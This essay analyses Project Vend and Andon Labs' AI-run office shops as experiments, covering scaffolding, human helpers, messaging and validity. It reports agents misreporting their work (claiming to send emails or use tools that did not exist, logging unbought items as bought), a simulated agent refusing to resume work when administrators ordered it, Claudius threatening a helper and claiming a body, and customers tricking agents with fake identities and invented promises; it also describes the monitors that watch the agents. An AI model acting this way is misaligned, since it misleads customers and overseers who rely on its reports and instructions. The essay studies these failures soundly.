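# Running a Real Office Shop with an AI Agent as an Experimental Design

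## What an AI-run office shop is, and how Project Vend began

An AI-run office shop is a small shop or vending cabinet inside a workplace. Software, rather than a human manager, decides what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder. The shop sells real goods for real money, mostly to people who work in the building. The best-known case is Project Vend, which the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office from the spring of 2025. The first shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, made the business decisions, and the companies nicknamed it Claudius.

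Most people who have heard of Project Vend know it through anecdotes, such as Claudius selling tungsten cubes at a loss or claiming for a day or so to be a person in a blue blazer. Anthropic called the project a "free-form experiment", but we can still examine it like any other experiment by asking what the experimenters changed, what they left alone, who the subjects were, and whether the same thing would happen somewhere else.

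### The machinery in plain words

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, it produces more, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers then train it further to respond like a helpful assistant. On its own, the model can only produce text, so it cannot look into a refrigerator or change a price.

Tool calls let a language model, which only produces text, do things like search the web or set a price at the checkout. The developers tell the model which commands exist. When the model writes one in the right form, ordinary software outside the model carries it out and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next step, which may be another command. An agent is a model that runs in this kind of loop, working at a task over many steps without a person typing in each one.

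In one example from the first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, someone asked whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. The agent used its search tool and quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities. It could then write to a supplier, promise the customer a delivery and later set a price. The agent only ever read and wrote text, and software and people did the rest of the work.

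A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a shop that runs for weeks produces far more requests, orders, prices and replies than fit in it. Anthropic therefore gave Claudius tools for keeping notes on information such as current balances and projected cash flow. An agent effectively loses anything that leaves the window without being saved in its notes. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected this limit was why an agent running a café ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Once an old order leaves the window, she explained, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

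The notes, tools, standing instructions, procedures and links to messaging and checkout make up the scaffolding, meaning everything the developers build around the model. The same model can do badly with one scaffolding and well with another, and Anthropic attributed many of Claudius's early mistakes to missing scaffolding, such as the lack of a system for keeping track of customers. A trial of this sort therefore always tests the model in combination with its particular scaffolding, its human helpers and, later in Project Vend, other agents that acted as managers and colleagues.

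Part of the scaffolding is a text that the model receives first. In phase one, the first of the project's two reported periods, this text described the model as the owner of a vending machine whose task was "to generate profits from it" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It included the rule "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". It also gave the model a starting balance, a name, an email address, a rough limit on order size, and the information that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. The excerpt that Anthropic printed doesn't mention discounts or what to do when a customer argues over the price.

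### The two companies and their reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published Project Vend through its Frontier Red Team. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave, in order to find its faults before someone else does.

Andon Labs is much smaller. It went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds young companies, in early 2024. Y Combinator's undated profile, *Andon Labs*, lists eight staff and a founding year of 2023. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, met at school in Sweden and studied machine learning. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), reading about AI safety convinced them to start a company to address the risks of AI and make its capabilities visible. They had already published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business, and Project Vend was their first test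 in the physical world.

A shop is a useful test partly because it runs for a long time. Anthropic argued that the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in, which a ten-minute conversation cannot test. One of Claudius's failures would have looked like a success in a single conversation. An employee pointed out that Claudius was offering a special discount to Anthropic employees when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

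The other reason is that the business is simple. The shopkeeper has to buy goods, sell them at a higher price and avoid running out. Anthropic reasoned that if an agent fails even at this, "vibe management" will not soon follow "vibe coding", in which a person lets a model write software and mostly looks on. If the agent succeeds, existing firms might grow faster and new kinds of business might appear, with consequences for people's jobs.

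This reasoning is sensible but lopsided. Failure at an easy job should tell us more about how a model would handle hard ones than success does, but only if the model caused the failure. Anthropic concluded that better prompts and tools would probably fix much of the trouble, and the experimenters had supplied the original ones. A bad month in phase one therefore reflects on the whole setup, and it is still unclear how much of the blame belongs to Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model it used.

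Both companies also gave safety reasons. Anthropic pointed out that an agent able to earn money reliably could earn it for criminals, or could eventually gather resources that no human oversees. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) explains that the company wants to know how well its agents do the job, because broad automation could change society quickly. It also wants to catch them acting in ways nobody intended, from deceiving customers to seeking power. The hope is to expose such problems while only a small stock of snacks is at stake.

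The founders are not neutral observers. "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization", Petersson said on a podcast that Observer quotes, adding that the parts that do not work are informative too. On its Y Combinator profile, the company calls safety that relies on humans in the loop "a mirage". Yet in August 2025 it still kept a human in the loop for every final purchase, a sensible precaution given that customers had just talked an agent into reselling MacBooks for $5 each. Petersson also sometimes claims much more in public than the written reports support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original premise as a business with "no human input" and quotes Petersson as doubting that humans could now do much better. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the same shop's agents still needed a great deal of human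 support, both to carry and stack things and to get them out of trouble with customers. Where the two accounts conflict, the written reports deserve more trust because they are more detailed and include admissions that their writers had no commercial reason to make.

### From one refrigerator to a platform

The work began with one shop and has grown into a small group of related pilots, trials in which an agent deals with real goods, money and people.

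- Spring 2025: phase one of Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the San Francisco shop for about a month and lost money, and Anthropic reported on it in June.
- August 2025: Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of several AI and AI-adjacent companies. It counted more than 500 users, six language models and a little over $14,000 in total sales, or roughly $2,000 a machine.
- December 2025: phase two. The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared on 18 December and covered a longer period in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 ran the business, with a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London.
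- Late 2025: the Wall Street Journal trial. Anthropic let the newspaper's reporters test the setups of both phases in their own newsroom, where they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).
- April 2026: Andon Market, a shop on a San Francisco street. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 and two human employees to manage.
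- April 2026: a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and orders the supplies while people make the coffee.
- August 2026: Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had forgotten the attendance policy that it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported.
- September 2026: Pion, the platform on which Andon Labs runs its own agents, opened to outsiders by waiting list. It gives agents a terminal, email, a telephone, a browser and banking, and the businesses on it were still losing money, according to a Russian-language news item, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).
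- November 2026: the Stockholm café was still unprofitable. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

Unlike a café, one of the later businesses, an office shop has no baristas to pay or labour inspectors to answer to, and its customers are a few steps away and can reach the agent by chat. Petersson told Fortune that agents do better when the operation is simpler, and that the vending machine remains among the best cases. The office shop is also the pilot that its operators have described most fully.

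### Internal, external and ecological validity

Researchers have established terms for the ways a study can mislead, and these apply to an office shop as well as they do to a drug trial.

Internal validity is how well a study shows that one thing caused another within the case studied. Claudius's shop did markedly better in phase two than in phase one, but the newer models were not the only change. Anthropic had also rewritten the instructions, added tools and put a second agent in charge as chief executive, and it kept changing things as it went, so that by its own account there was no "completely clean demarcation between phases". Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Neither of the two reports describes a comparison shop, running at the same time with the old model or a human manager, that could separate these causes. Andon Labs called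 its San Francisco store "a controlled experiment" in a statement that SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reprinted, but the statement goes on to describe guaranteed pay and legal protection for the staff, not a control group.

External validity is how far a finding holds for other places, people, times and systems. A profit earned from one set of customers does not show how another set will behave. By late 2025 the shops in Anthropic's offices had few loss-making weeks, but The Wall Street Journal's reporters emptied the AI-run machine in their newsroom. The reporters had every incentive to do so, and customers elsewhere might have treated the agent better.

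Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test resemble those to which its result is meant to apply. An office shop is realistic in that it sells real goods for real money, but its customers often behave unlike those of an ordinary shop. Andon Labs reported that people at every one of its locations tried to fool the agent or get it to break its rules, more than once on most days. The company welcomed this as free safety testing but conceded that it might "sacrifice some realism". Ordinary shops also have hagglers and thieves, but few have a clientele of engineers who try to outwit the shopkeeper for the challenge. These conditions are therefore poor for predicting the takings of a snack machine in an accountant's office, but rather good for learning how an agent stands up to people who are determined to cheat it.

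People have already drawn large conclusions from these small shops. After a month in which Claudius lost money, Anthropic wrote that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon", because the failures looked fixable. A year later Petersson gave Fortune a rough timetable for replacing the people in a business: zero years for a vending machine company, perhaps two for something like Walmart, and perhaps five for health care. Either forecast may prove right. But the evidence behind them starts with a refrigerator in a lunchroom. The people studying the shop stocked it, and its customers were colleagues of the people who built the model, which raises the question of what one such shop can show.

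## Stock, labour and payments: what the agent controls and what people do for it

Claudius could not lift cans or open parcels, and in phase two Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay suppliers. People did these things for it, and some of them also decided whether a purchase went ahead. The tungsten cube went through nearly every step of this process.

### The path of a tungsten cube

According to Lewis-Kraus in *What Is Claude?*, the craze for cubes began when an engineer at Anthropic asked for a one-inch cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that even a small block is surprisingly heavy. Soon nearly everyone wanted one, and the shop was still selling cubes in phase two, some of them with a logo. Anthropic and Andon Labs described enough of the steps to show how an order would have gone in phase two and how phase one differed, though nobody has published the full history of a single cube.

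Customers placed orders by writing what they wanted on Slack, the office messaging service, and Claudius decided whether the shop would supply it. Claudius had only the message text and the sender's name to go on, so it could easily mistake a joke for a serious order. Anthropic describes the first request for a cube as light-hearted. In phase two, Claudius also had customer relationship management software, a database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, so it relied less on its own notes to remember who had asked for what.

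Claudius then looked for a seller with its search tool. In phase two it could also open web pages in a browser to read prices and delivery times. In phase one, when metal cubes were most popular, Anthropic found that Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, and some were below cost. The steepest fall on Anthropic's chart of the shop's finances came when Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus, probably describing the same episode, reports that a fire sale of cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent in one day in April.

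The agent also set prices and promised delivery dates. In phase two, Anthropic prompted Claudius to check both with its research tools before answering, and counted this among its most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic also changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. This is a useful safeguard for items in stock, but a special order has no purchase price to show until the item is bought, so those quotes still depended on the research.

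In phase one customers paid through Venmo, an American app for sending money. Anthropic reports that for a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that Claudius itself sent money to the invented account, which contributed to its cash-flow problems. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, because it comes from the people who ran the shop and because their list of the agent's phase one tools includes no way to send money. In phase two Claudius could create payment links, web links that each let a customer pay a particular bill. It could now collect the money before ordering the cube, so the shop would no longer be left with an unpaid-for cube if the customer changed their mind. Anthropic did not explain how the agent learned that a payment had arrived.

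A person then placed the order. Anthropic withheld the payment interface in phase two so that Claudius would always check with a human before buying anything. Claudius could choose the seller and the product but could not see the purchase itself. An agent in this position can give a false account of how its orders are placed. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs once asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it dealt with Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the final button. When he pressed it for details, the agent named the tool and listed its inputs, but Andon Labs reported that no such tool existed.

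A person also received the parcel, and the agent could detect its arrival only if somebody wrote to it or updated a record. The agent's own records could also show something as done before it was. Lichtenberg describes a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which took orders from about 25 Fortune editors and reporters before a conference. With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods only just arrived in time.

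Cubes with logos also had to be engraved. Anthropic's merchandise agent, Clothius, had found a way to sell some types of cube at a profit, and this became "markedly easier" once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and did the engraving in-house. Part of the improvement in cube sales therefore came from equipment that people bought and operated. Anthropic did not say whether the shop's accounts included the cost of the machine.

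Finally, someone put the cube on the shelf or handed it to the buyer. A customer who had not paid in advance paid at the self-checkout, at the price Claudius had set. If the customer walked off without paying, Claudius got no notice that the cube was gone.

### A cabinet without sensors

The phase one instructions described a vending machine that held about 10 products per slot, with separate storage for about 30 of each. The actual shop was a small refrigerator with baskets and an iPad. Anthropic listed no camera, scale or door sensor among the agent's tools. Claudius's information about the shop came from its instructions, its notes, the sales system and whatever people told it.

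The machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was larger but no better at reporting its contents. In an article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after it, described an IKEA cabinet with a giant fridge on one side and a touch-screen kiosk. It had no sensors, door locks or robotics. The shop relied on an honour system and a makeshift security camera that Stern fixed to the top. She received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and logged what was inside. Another copy of her article, *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), lists the agent's duties and explains the checkout. Buyers tapped the screen, selected an item and paid by card or phone, which was how Claudius tracked which goods were selling.

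With an honour system, the recorded stock can differ from the stock on the shelf. Suppose Stern logs 12 cans of cola and buyers record seven sales, so the system shows five cans. If two more people each took a can without tapping the screen, only three are left, and a miscount by Stern at the start would also make the record wrong. With two cans unrecorded, an agent that reorders when the record falls to three will reorder when only one can is on the shelf. It will appear to plan badly, although it followed a sensible rule using wrong figures.

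Spoilage causes similar trouble. On his first visit to Anthropic's lunchroom, Lewis-Kraus saw a bag of mouldy russet potatoes among the chilled goods. A checkout records sales but not spoilage, so the bag would have stayed on the books as ordinary unsold stock unless somebody reported the mould.

In phase two, an Anthropic employee claimed to have seen several people taking things from the fridge without paying, and reported this to Claudius. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both ideas were bad, but Claudius had few good options with this hardware. It would have done better to start by asking Andon Labs to count the stock, since the phase one instructions had listed inspecting the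 machine among Andon Labs' jobs.

Some of the agent's mistakes about the physical world would have happened even with better sensors and inventory tracking. Stern found a colleague searching the side of the newsroom machine for cash because Claudius had told her it had left some there. The agent had no way to leave cash anywhere, and its instructions should have made that clear.

### The hourly fee and the hidden wholesaler

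The hourly fee in the phase one instructions applied only to physical labour, and questions were free. The printed text has a placeholder instead of the amount. Anthropic also did not report how many hours the shop used, or whether anyone deducted the fee from its balance. An hourly fee gives an agent a reason to economise, for instance by combining two restocking trips, but without those figures an outsider cannot tell whether Claudius responded to it. Andon Labs' safety report of August 2025 also mentions a fee, which covered help with ordering as well as physical tasks, but does not give the amount.

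In phase one Andon Labs, which was evaluating Claudius, acted as both its hired helpers and its wholesaler. Nobody told Claudius about the wholesaler role, so it believed that its suppliers and helpers were separate. The email tool it used to write to suppliers could not send real email. Lewis-Kraus gives a slightly different account, in which messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs first as a precaution. In both accounts, a person at Andon Labs could read a message before any outside firm did.

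This arrangement was sensible with an untested agent. A later Andon Labs agent, acting for a customer who had pretended to have a $1 million budget, tried to email MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms, and a human reviewer stopped the message. But the arrangement also made buying much easier. Claudius had to find products on the web, which it did fairly well. It did not have to deal with a wholesaler who ignores small orders, wants payment in advance, or sends the wrong box and then stops answering. Andon Labs had a strong reason to keep the shop supplied, because the experiment could not run without stock.

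The shop's accounts also depend on the prices Andon Labs charged as the hidden wholesaler, and Anthropic did not explain how Andon Labs set them. If it passed on retail prices with delivery added, the shop had thin margins before Claudius made any mistakes. If it left out delivery costs, the shop looked more profitable than it was. The cubes lost money either way, because Claudius priced them below what it had paid, but a profit or loss of a few per cent on crisps could depend on which method the experimenters chose.

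Phase two seems to have been closer to ordinary trade. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's diagram of the new setup shows links to wholesalers and to Andon Labs as a logistics partner. Claudius could also compare real suppliers in its browser, but every purchase still went through a person.

### Who was allowed to spend

The rules were looser in the newsroom, and they changed during the three weeks. According to the Journal's own list of duties, Stern had to approve each purchase in the first version of the setup, and only the second version let Claudius place individual orders of up to $80 by itself. Wilkins gives the same sequence in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) mentions the $1,000 starting balance and the $80 limit as if both had applied throughout, so a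 reader could wrongly conclude that the agent broke its spending limit to buy a PlayStation 5, which costs several times as much.

In Stern's account, Claudius agreed to buy the PlayStation, the live fish and the wine in the first version. Under the rules she describes, the purchases also needed her approval. All of them arrived, but she does not explain why she let them through. As a reporter writing about an experiment, she had less reason than Andon Labs to protect the shop's margins, and refusing would have made the story less interesting. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which may be why the headline gives the losses as hundreds of dollars while the article has Claudius more than $1,000 in the red. Stern doesn't give the figures needed to check this.

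The newsroom's largest known purchase, a games console for a snack cabinet, took both an agent and a permissive human, so it doesn't show what an agent does with unsupervised access to money. Andon Labs has since gone further at its San Francisco store by giving the agent Luna a corporate credit card along with a budget, according to Observer. When an agent has its own card, purchases are easier to attribute to it, and mistakes cost more.

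The table sets out who did each job. "Not stated" means that the published accounts leave the point open.

| Task | Phase one | Phase two | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goods | Agent, often at customers' request | Agents, often at customers' request | Agent, often at reporters' request |
| Setting prices | Agent | Agent, with compulsory checks and a chief-executive agent above it | Agent; prices synced to the kiosk |
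| Buying from suppliers | Agent ordered by simulated email; Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | Agent proposed; a person had to be consulted | First version: Stern approved. Second version: agent alone up to $80; larger orders not stated |
| Paying suppliers | Not stated | A person, though whose account is not stated | Not stated |
| Taking customers' money | iPad self-checkout and Venmo | Self-checkout and payment links | Kiosk, by card or phone |
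| Restocking | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs staff, and one named helper in each of two other offices | Stern |
| Refunds | Not stated | Chief-executive agent authorised them; Andon Labs probably paid them by hand | Not stated |
| Counting stock | Agent monitored stock levels; any count by hand not stated | Agent used an inventory system; any count by hand not stated | Stern logged the contents; the kiosk recorded sales |

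The entry on refunds combines two sources. Anthropic reported that its chief-executive agent approved refunds. Andon Labs wrote that it handled refunds manually at an office it did not name. That deployment had a chief executive and two other agents, which matches Project Vend.

### What the human steps do to the results

Human approval keeps some of the agent's worst decisions out of the accounts. The $5 MacBooks, for instance, cost the shop nothing. In a larger case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own tally, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It had roughly $1,000 in its account. After someone questioned whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders, so its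 cash balance barely changed.

This makes losses easier to interpret than profits. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. If the interventions mostly helped, the agents would have done even worse alone, so the negative finding is fairly secure. A profit in phase two could come from a competent agent, or from an incompetent one if the person with the payment card refused its most expensive ideas.

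Having a person approve the agent's purchases is reasonable if the aim is to learn how an agent performs under supervision, which is how a cautious business would use it. Ordinary companies also require a signature for a junior buyer's large orders, and the buyer's record is still meaningful. But a shop run this way can't support the claim that the agent ran it alone. Even for supervised use, one would need to know what the supervisor did. Approving any legal purchase is a different experimental treatment from quietly rejecting silly ones, and the newsroom's PlayStation suggests how much the two can differ.

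Helpful people can also hide errors that never threaten a large loss. If Claudius asked for a product under slightly the wrong name, the person buying it would probably work out what it meant, and the order would leave no trace of the mistake. After its argument with Backlund, the agent with the imaginary Amazon script asked a card holder to order an Apple Watch at $299. Backlund had discovered the agent's false belief in the script only because he asked. When a person places an order for the agent, the goods arrive just as they would if the script existed, so the belief can survive many successful purchases.

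People also introduce errors. In the deployment with manual refunds, Andon Labs' staff were slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. After noting more than 30 minutes without a response, the chief-executive agent began writing about a nuclear payment apocalypse and produced many useless notes and tasks. The model was at fault for overreacting, and a half-hour wait is normal in an office. But an automatic refund system would have prevented the delay, so the incident measures the model's response to slow staff as much as its ability to manage refunds.

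When an order goes unfulfilled, it can be hard to say afterwards who was at fault. Lewis-Kraus writes that when several customers complained about unfulfilled orders, Claudius accused an Andon Labs employee of unprofessional behaviour and threatened to find another service provider. Anthropic's account starts with Claudius inventing a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent "Sarah" at Andon Labs. Neither account explains why the orders were unfulfilled. The agent might have forgotten to place them, Andon Labs might have been slow to fill them, or a supplier might have run out.

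A few simple measures would separate these causes. The experimenters could give the human buyer a written rule, such as placing every legal order that the balance covers, and record each refusal with the price of the goods. They could also time every restocking job from request to completion, and have someone count the shelves once a week to check the inventory system. Anthropic kept a similar record for its AI chief executive and compared its approvals with its refusals in the phase two report. Neither that report nor Andon Labs' safety report gives such figures for the people who placed the orders.

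## Messaging channels: how customers, suppliers and helpers reach the agent

Claudius learned much of what it knew about its shop from messages. Customers used Slack to ask for products, haggle and report late deliveries, and Claudius used it to advertise. Anthropic described how Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to everyone in its channel after an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual goods. The channel also gave the experimenters a data record, and Andon Labs regularly checked on its agents by reading their Slack messages. Because orders, complaints, advertising and the record all shared one channel, any change to it could affect both the shop's trade and the evidence about that trade.

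### What the model reads when a customer writes

When a customer asks where her order is, software linked to Slack turns the message into text, attaches her name and adds it to the model's next input. This input typically starts with the standing instructions, followed by as much of the history as fits: other customers' messages, the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls.

Customers can scroll up in Slack to find what the agent promised last week, but the agent may not be able to. Once the promise has left its context window, the agent can recover it only by checking a note it wrote or, in phase two, an entry it made in the customer database. Andon Labs blamed wrong answers about special orders on agents failing to record information and failing to check their records. The agents usually apologised and corrected themselves when challenged, but that only helps customers who already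 suspect the answer is wrong.

Forgetting can also cost money. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said that one of his team tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying it had already committed to a discount. Anthropic's list of phase one tools does not include a way to search old Slack messages. Without one, an agent that forgets its promises can either believe everyone who claims an earlier promise or turn away honest customers. A search tool would be a simple remedy, and it would let the experimenters tell poor memory from poor judgement.

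The chat is also an incomplete record, because it shows what an agent wrote and not what it did. Lukas Petersson once asked an Andon Labs agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for the latest monthly safety inspection document. No such document existed, but the agent posted an invented link and a summary of the findings, and claimed to have emailed him the PDF. To anyone reading only the channel, the reply would have looked quick and helpful, but the agent's reasoning text contained the lines "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

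Andon Labs therefore tells its reasoning models to summarise their reasoning in writing, and has other language models monitor the agents' output in real time. To save money, these monitors read only short, overlapping stretches, so they often can't tell whether a statement is true. The company periodically gives a reasoning model much longer stretches to search for misbehaviour that builds up slowly. It also sends each agent a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. This message is a measurement, but it may also be a treatment, since Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helps keep it on track.

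### One customer's discount in front of everybody

In phase one, customers on Slack talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it then let many other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. When an agent grants a discount in a public channel, everyone can see which argument worked and ask for the same price, so it can lose margin on more sales than it would in a private conversation.

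Corrections also happen in public. Anthropic reported that in phase two, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were ready to agree, but they cancelled the plan after another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. If the engineer had asked in private, there might have been no one to object.

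Private messages would not fully separate customers if the agent kept them all in one history. In phase two, staff persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off, so one person's request changed what everyone received. In the deployment with the $1 happy hour, a customer had asked the agent to put trust and business scores in all its messages, and Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to focus far more on these scores than on profits. Giving each customer a separate history would prevent one customer's request from affecting the others' messages, but the agent would then need another way to detect that ten people want the same drink.

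The newsroom trial suggests that a bigger channel is harder to manage, but doesn't show why. Stern's article, as carried by To Vima, describes an agent that stuck to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the channel and weakened after she opened the channel to nearly 70. Anthropic and Andon Labs later suggested that a full context window might have contributed to the agent's collapse. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that an agent given a hundred requests in parallel "gets a bit overwhelmed". But 70 journalists also make more attempts to cheat than five do, and can copy whatever succeeds. Alternating weeks of shared and private messaging, with the same customers, would help separate these effects. Neither company reports whether customers could write to the agent privately.

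The shared channel also means that the 500-odd users of Andon Labs' seven machines were not independent tests of how an agent treats a customer. If one person's success changes the next person's price, an effect statisticians call interference between subjects, the number of independent observations is closer to seven than to 500.

### Names, authority and outgoing mail

A human shopkeeper in an office knows many customers by sight. Andon Labs' agents at first saw only Slack display names, which don't prove who is writing, so people could mislead an agent about who they were. One agent was misled this way into agreeing to the $5 MacBooks, but the human check on purchases stopped the order. Andon Labs classed the incident as a failure of scaffolding. That is fair for the mistake about identity, because the agent had nothing to check the name against, but a competent shopkeeper would have questioned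 the $5 price whoever the customer was.

Verified accounts would solve only part of the problem. When Claudius held a vote on a name for the new chief-executive agent, an employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for one candidate, and Claudius believed it without evidence. Verifying the employee's identity would not have helped, because the doubt was about whether they could speak for the others. In phase two Claudius also received a tool for creating and reading Google forms, which would have been enough to run a ballot.

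Outgoing mail was under much tighter control than chat. The phase one email tool sent no real mail, and human review stopped the enquiry to MIT. These controls protected outsiders from misleading requests. In the MIT draft, the agent introduced its business as a "B2B services company" developing an "algorithm sourcing service" and asked for a consultation about licensing terms, without mentioning a vending machine. MIT's staff would have had little reason to suspect that a customer had made up the $1 million budget behind the request.

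Before Claudius opened its shop, an agent in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, wrote a similar draft. After ten days without sales, the agent decided to close the business, then noticed that it was still being charged a $2 fee. It drafted an email to the FBI's cyber crimes division reporting an "automated cyber financial crime", and refused to go back to work when the administrators told it to. According to CBS News, the agent's emails never went out.

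Unsent drafts like these are decent evidence of what an agent would do with a working mailbox, provided it believed that the mailbox worked. We can't tell from them whether MIT would have replied or how the agent would have handled a polite refusal. Andon Labs doesn't say whether the agent learned that its email had been stopped, and an agent that didn't know might have gone on waiting for an answer. The company also doesn't say how many drafts its reviewers passed and rejected, so we don't know whether the MIT letter was a rare oddity, as it would be if they reject one draft in 500, or whether they reject so many, say one in ten, that the agent isn't ready for an unsupervised mailbox.

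### What the agent was told, and the episode of 31 March

The experimenters told their agents some things that were untrue. In phase one, they told Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was using Slack. The instructions Anthropic published list email addresses for the agent and for Andon Labs, and don't mention Slack. In later deployments, Andon Labs told agents that nobody else could see their private notes, but staff and oversight models read them.

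The untruth about private notes is more useful than the one about email, because it gives the experimenters a chance to catch an agent writing something it would hide from them. It may not work for long, because Andon Labs has described it in a public report that an agent with web search could find. Anthropic gave no reason for the untruth about email, which may have been an oversight. But Claudius discovered it, and Anthropic mentioned it when trying to explain the two strangest days of the project.

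On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Lewis-Kraus adds that Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management about the employee's "unprofessional language and tone", and said it had also telephoned the main office to complain. Axel Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, since Andon Labs had no main office. Claudius insisted that it had been to the company's headquarters in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the Simpsons' address. In Anthropic's account, Claudius claimed to have gone there to sign the original contract.

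The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Graham recalled that it invited an employee who had asked about an order to meet it on the eighth floor. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry parcels. Claudius reacted with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. There had been no meeting, modification or joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled staff, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop. The false memory seems to have helped in this case, but an agent that relies on its notes has no easy way to tell an invented meeting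 from a real one.

Anthropic wrote that it did not understand "what exactly triggered the identity confusion" or how Claudius recovered. Graham said "we just genuinely don't know" when CBS asked him in November 2025 where the blazer and tie had come from.

### Did the false description contribute?

Anthropic mentioned the email discrepancy while discussing possible causes, but did not claim that it was one. The idea is somewhat plausible, because an agent that finds one of its instructions to be false has some reason to doubt the rest, including the statement that it was a digital agent. Claudius's instructions also described it as the owner of a business with a home office, which sounds more like a person than a program.

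The timing is harder to explain because, as far as Anthropic's account shows, the false description was there from the start, but the confusion lasted less than two days of a trial of about a month. Claudius's discovery that the description was false could have triggered the confusion, but only if it came shortly before the first signs of trouble. Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius found out, though anyone with the logs could check. If it was during the argument on 1 April, the discovery can't have caused Claudius to invent Sarah the day before.

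*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a later paper by three Anthropic researchers, offers an explanation that doesn't involve the shop's setup. It argues that a language model first learns to imitate the characters in its training text, many of them human, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Sometimes the model plays the Assistant as if it were literally a person. Besides the blazer, the paper cites OpenAI's o3 model, which claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model that wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Models evidently claim human attributes even without a mislabelled Slack channel. Sonnet 3.7 made a similar mistake in the newsroom when it said it had left cash beside the machine.

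This explains why the confusion took a human form better than why it began on 31 March. The other idea could also be true, since a contradiction in the instructions might make a model more likely to slip out of the Assistant character. Anthropic also stressed that models are unpredictable when they work through very long histories, which is another possible cause.

A controlled comparison could separate these explanations. Experimenters would run the same model many times from the saved history up to midday on 31 March, with simulated customers and helpers. One set of runs would keep the original instructions. A second would describe Slack correctly and remove any earlier discussion of the discrepancy. A third would keep the false description but shorten the history. People who did not know which version they were reading would count the runs in which the agent claimed to have a body or to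 have met someone in person.

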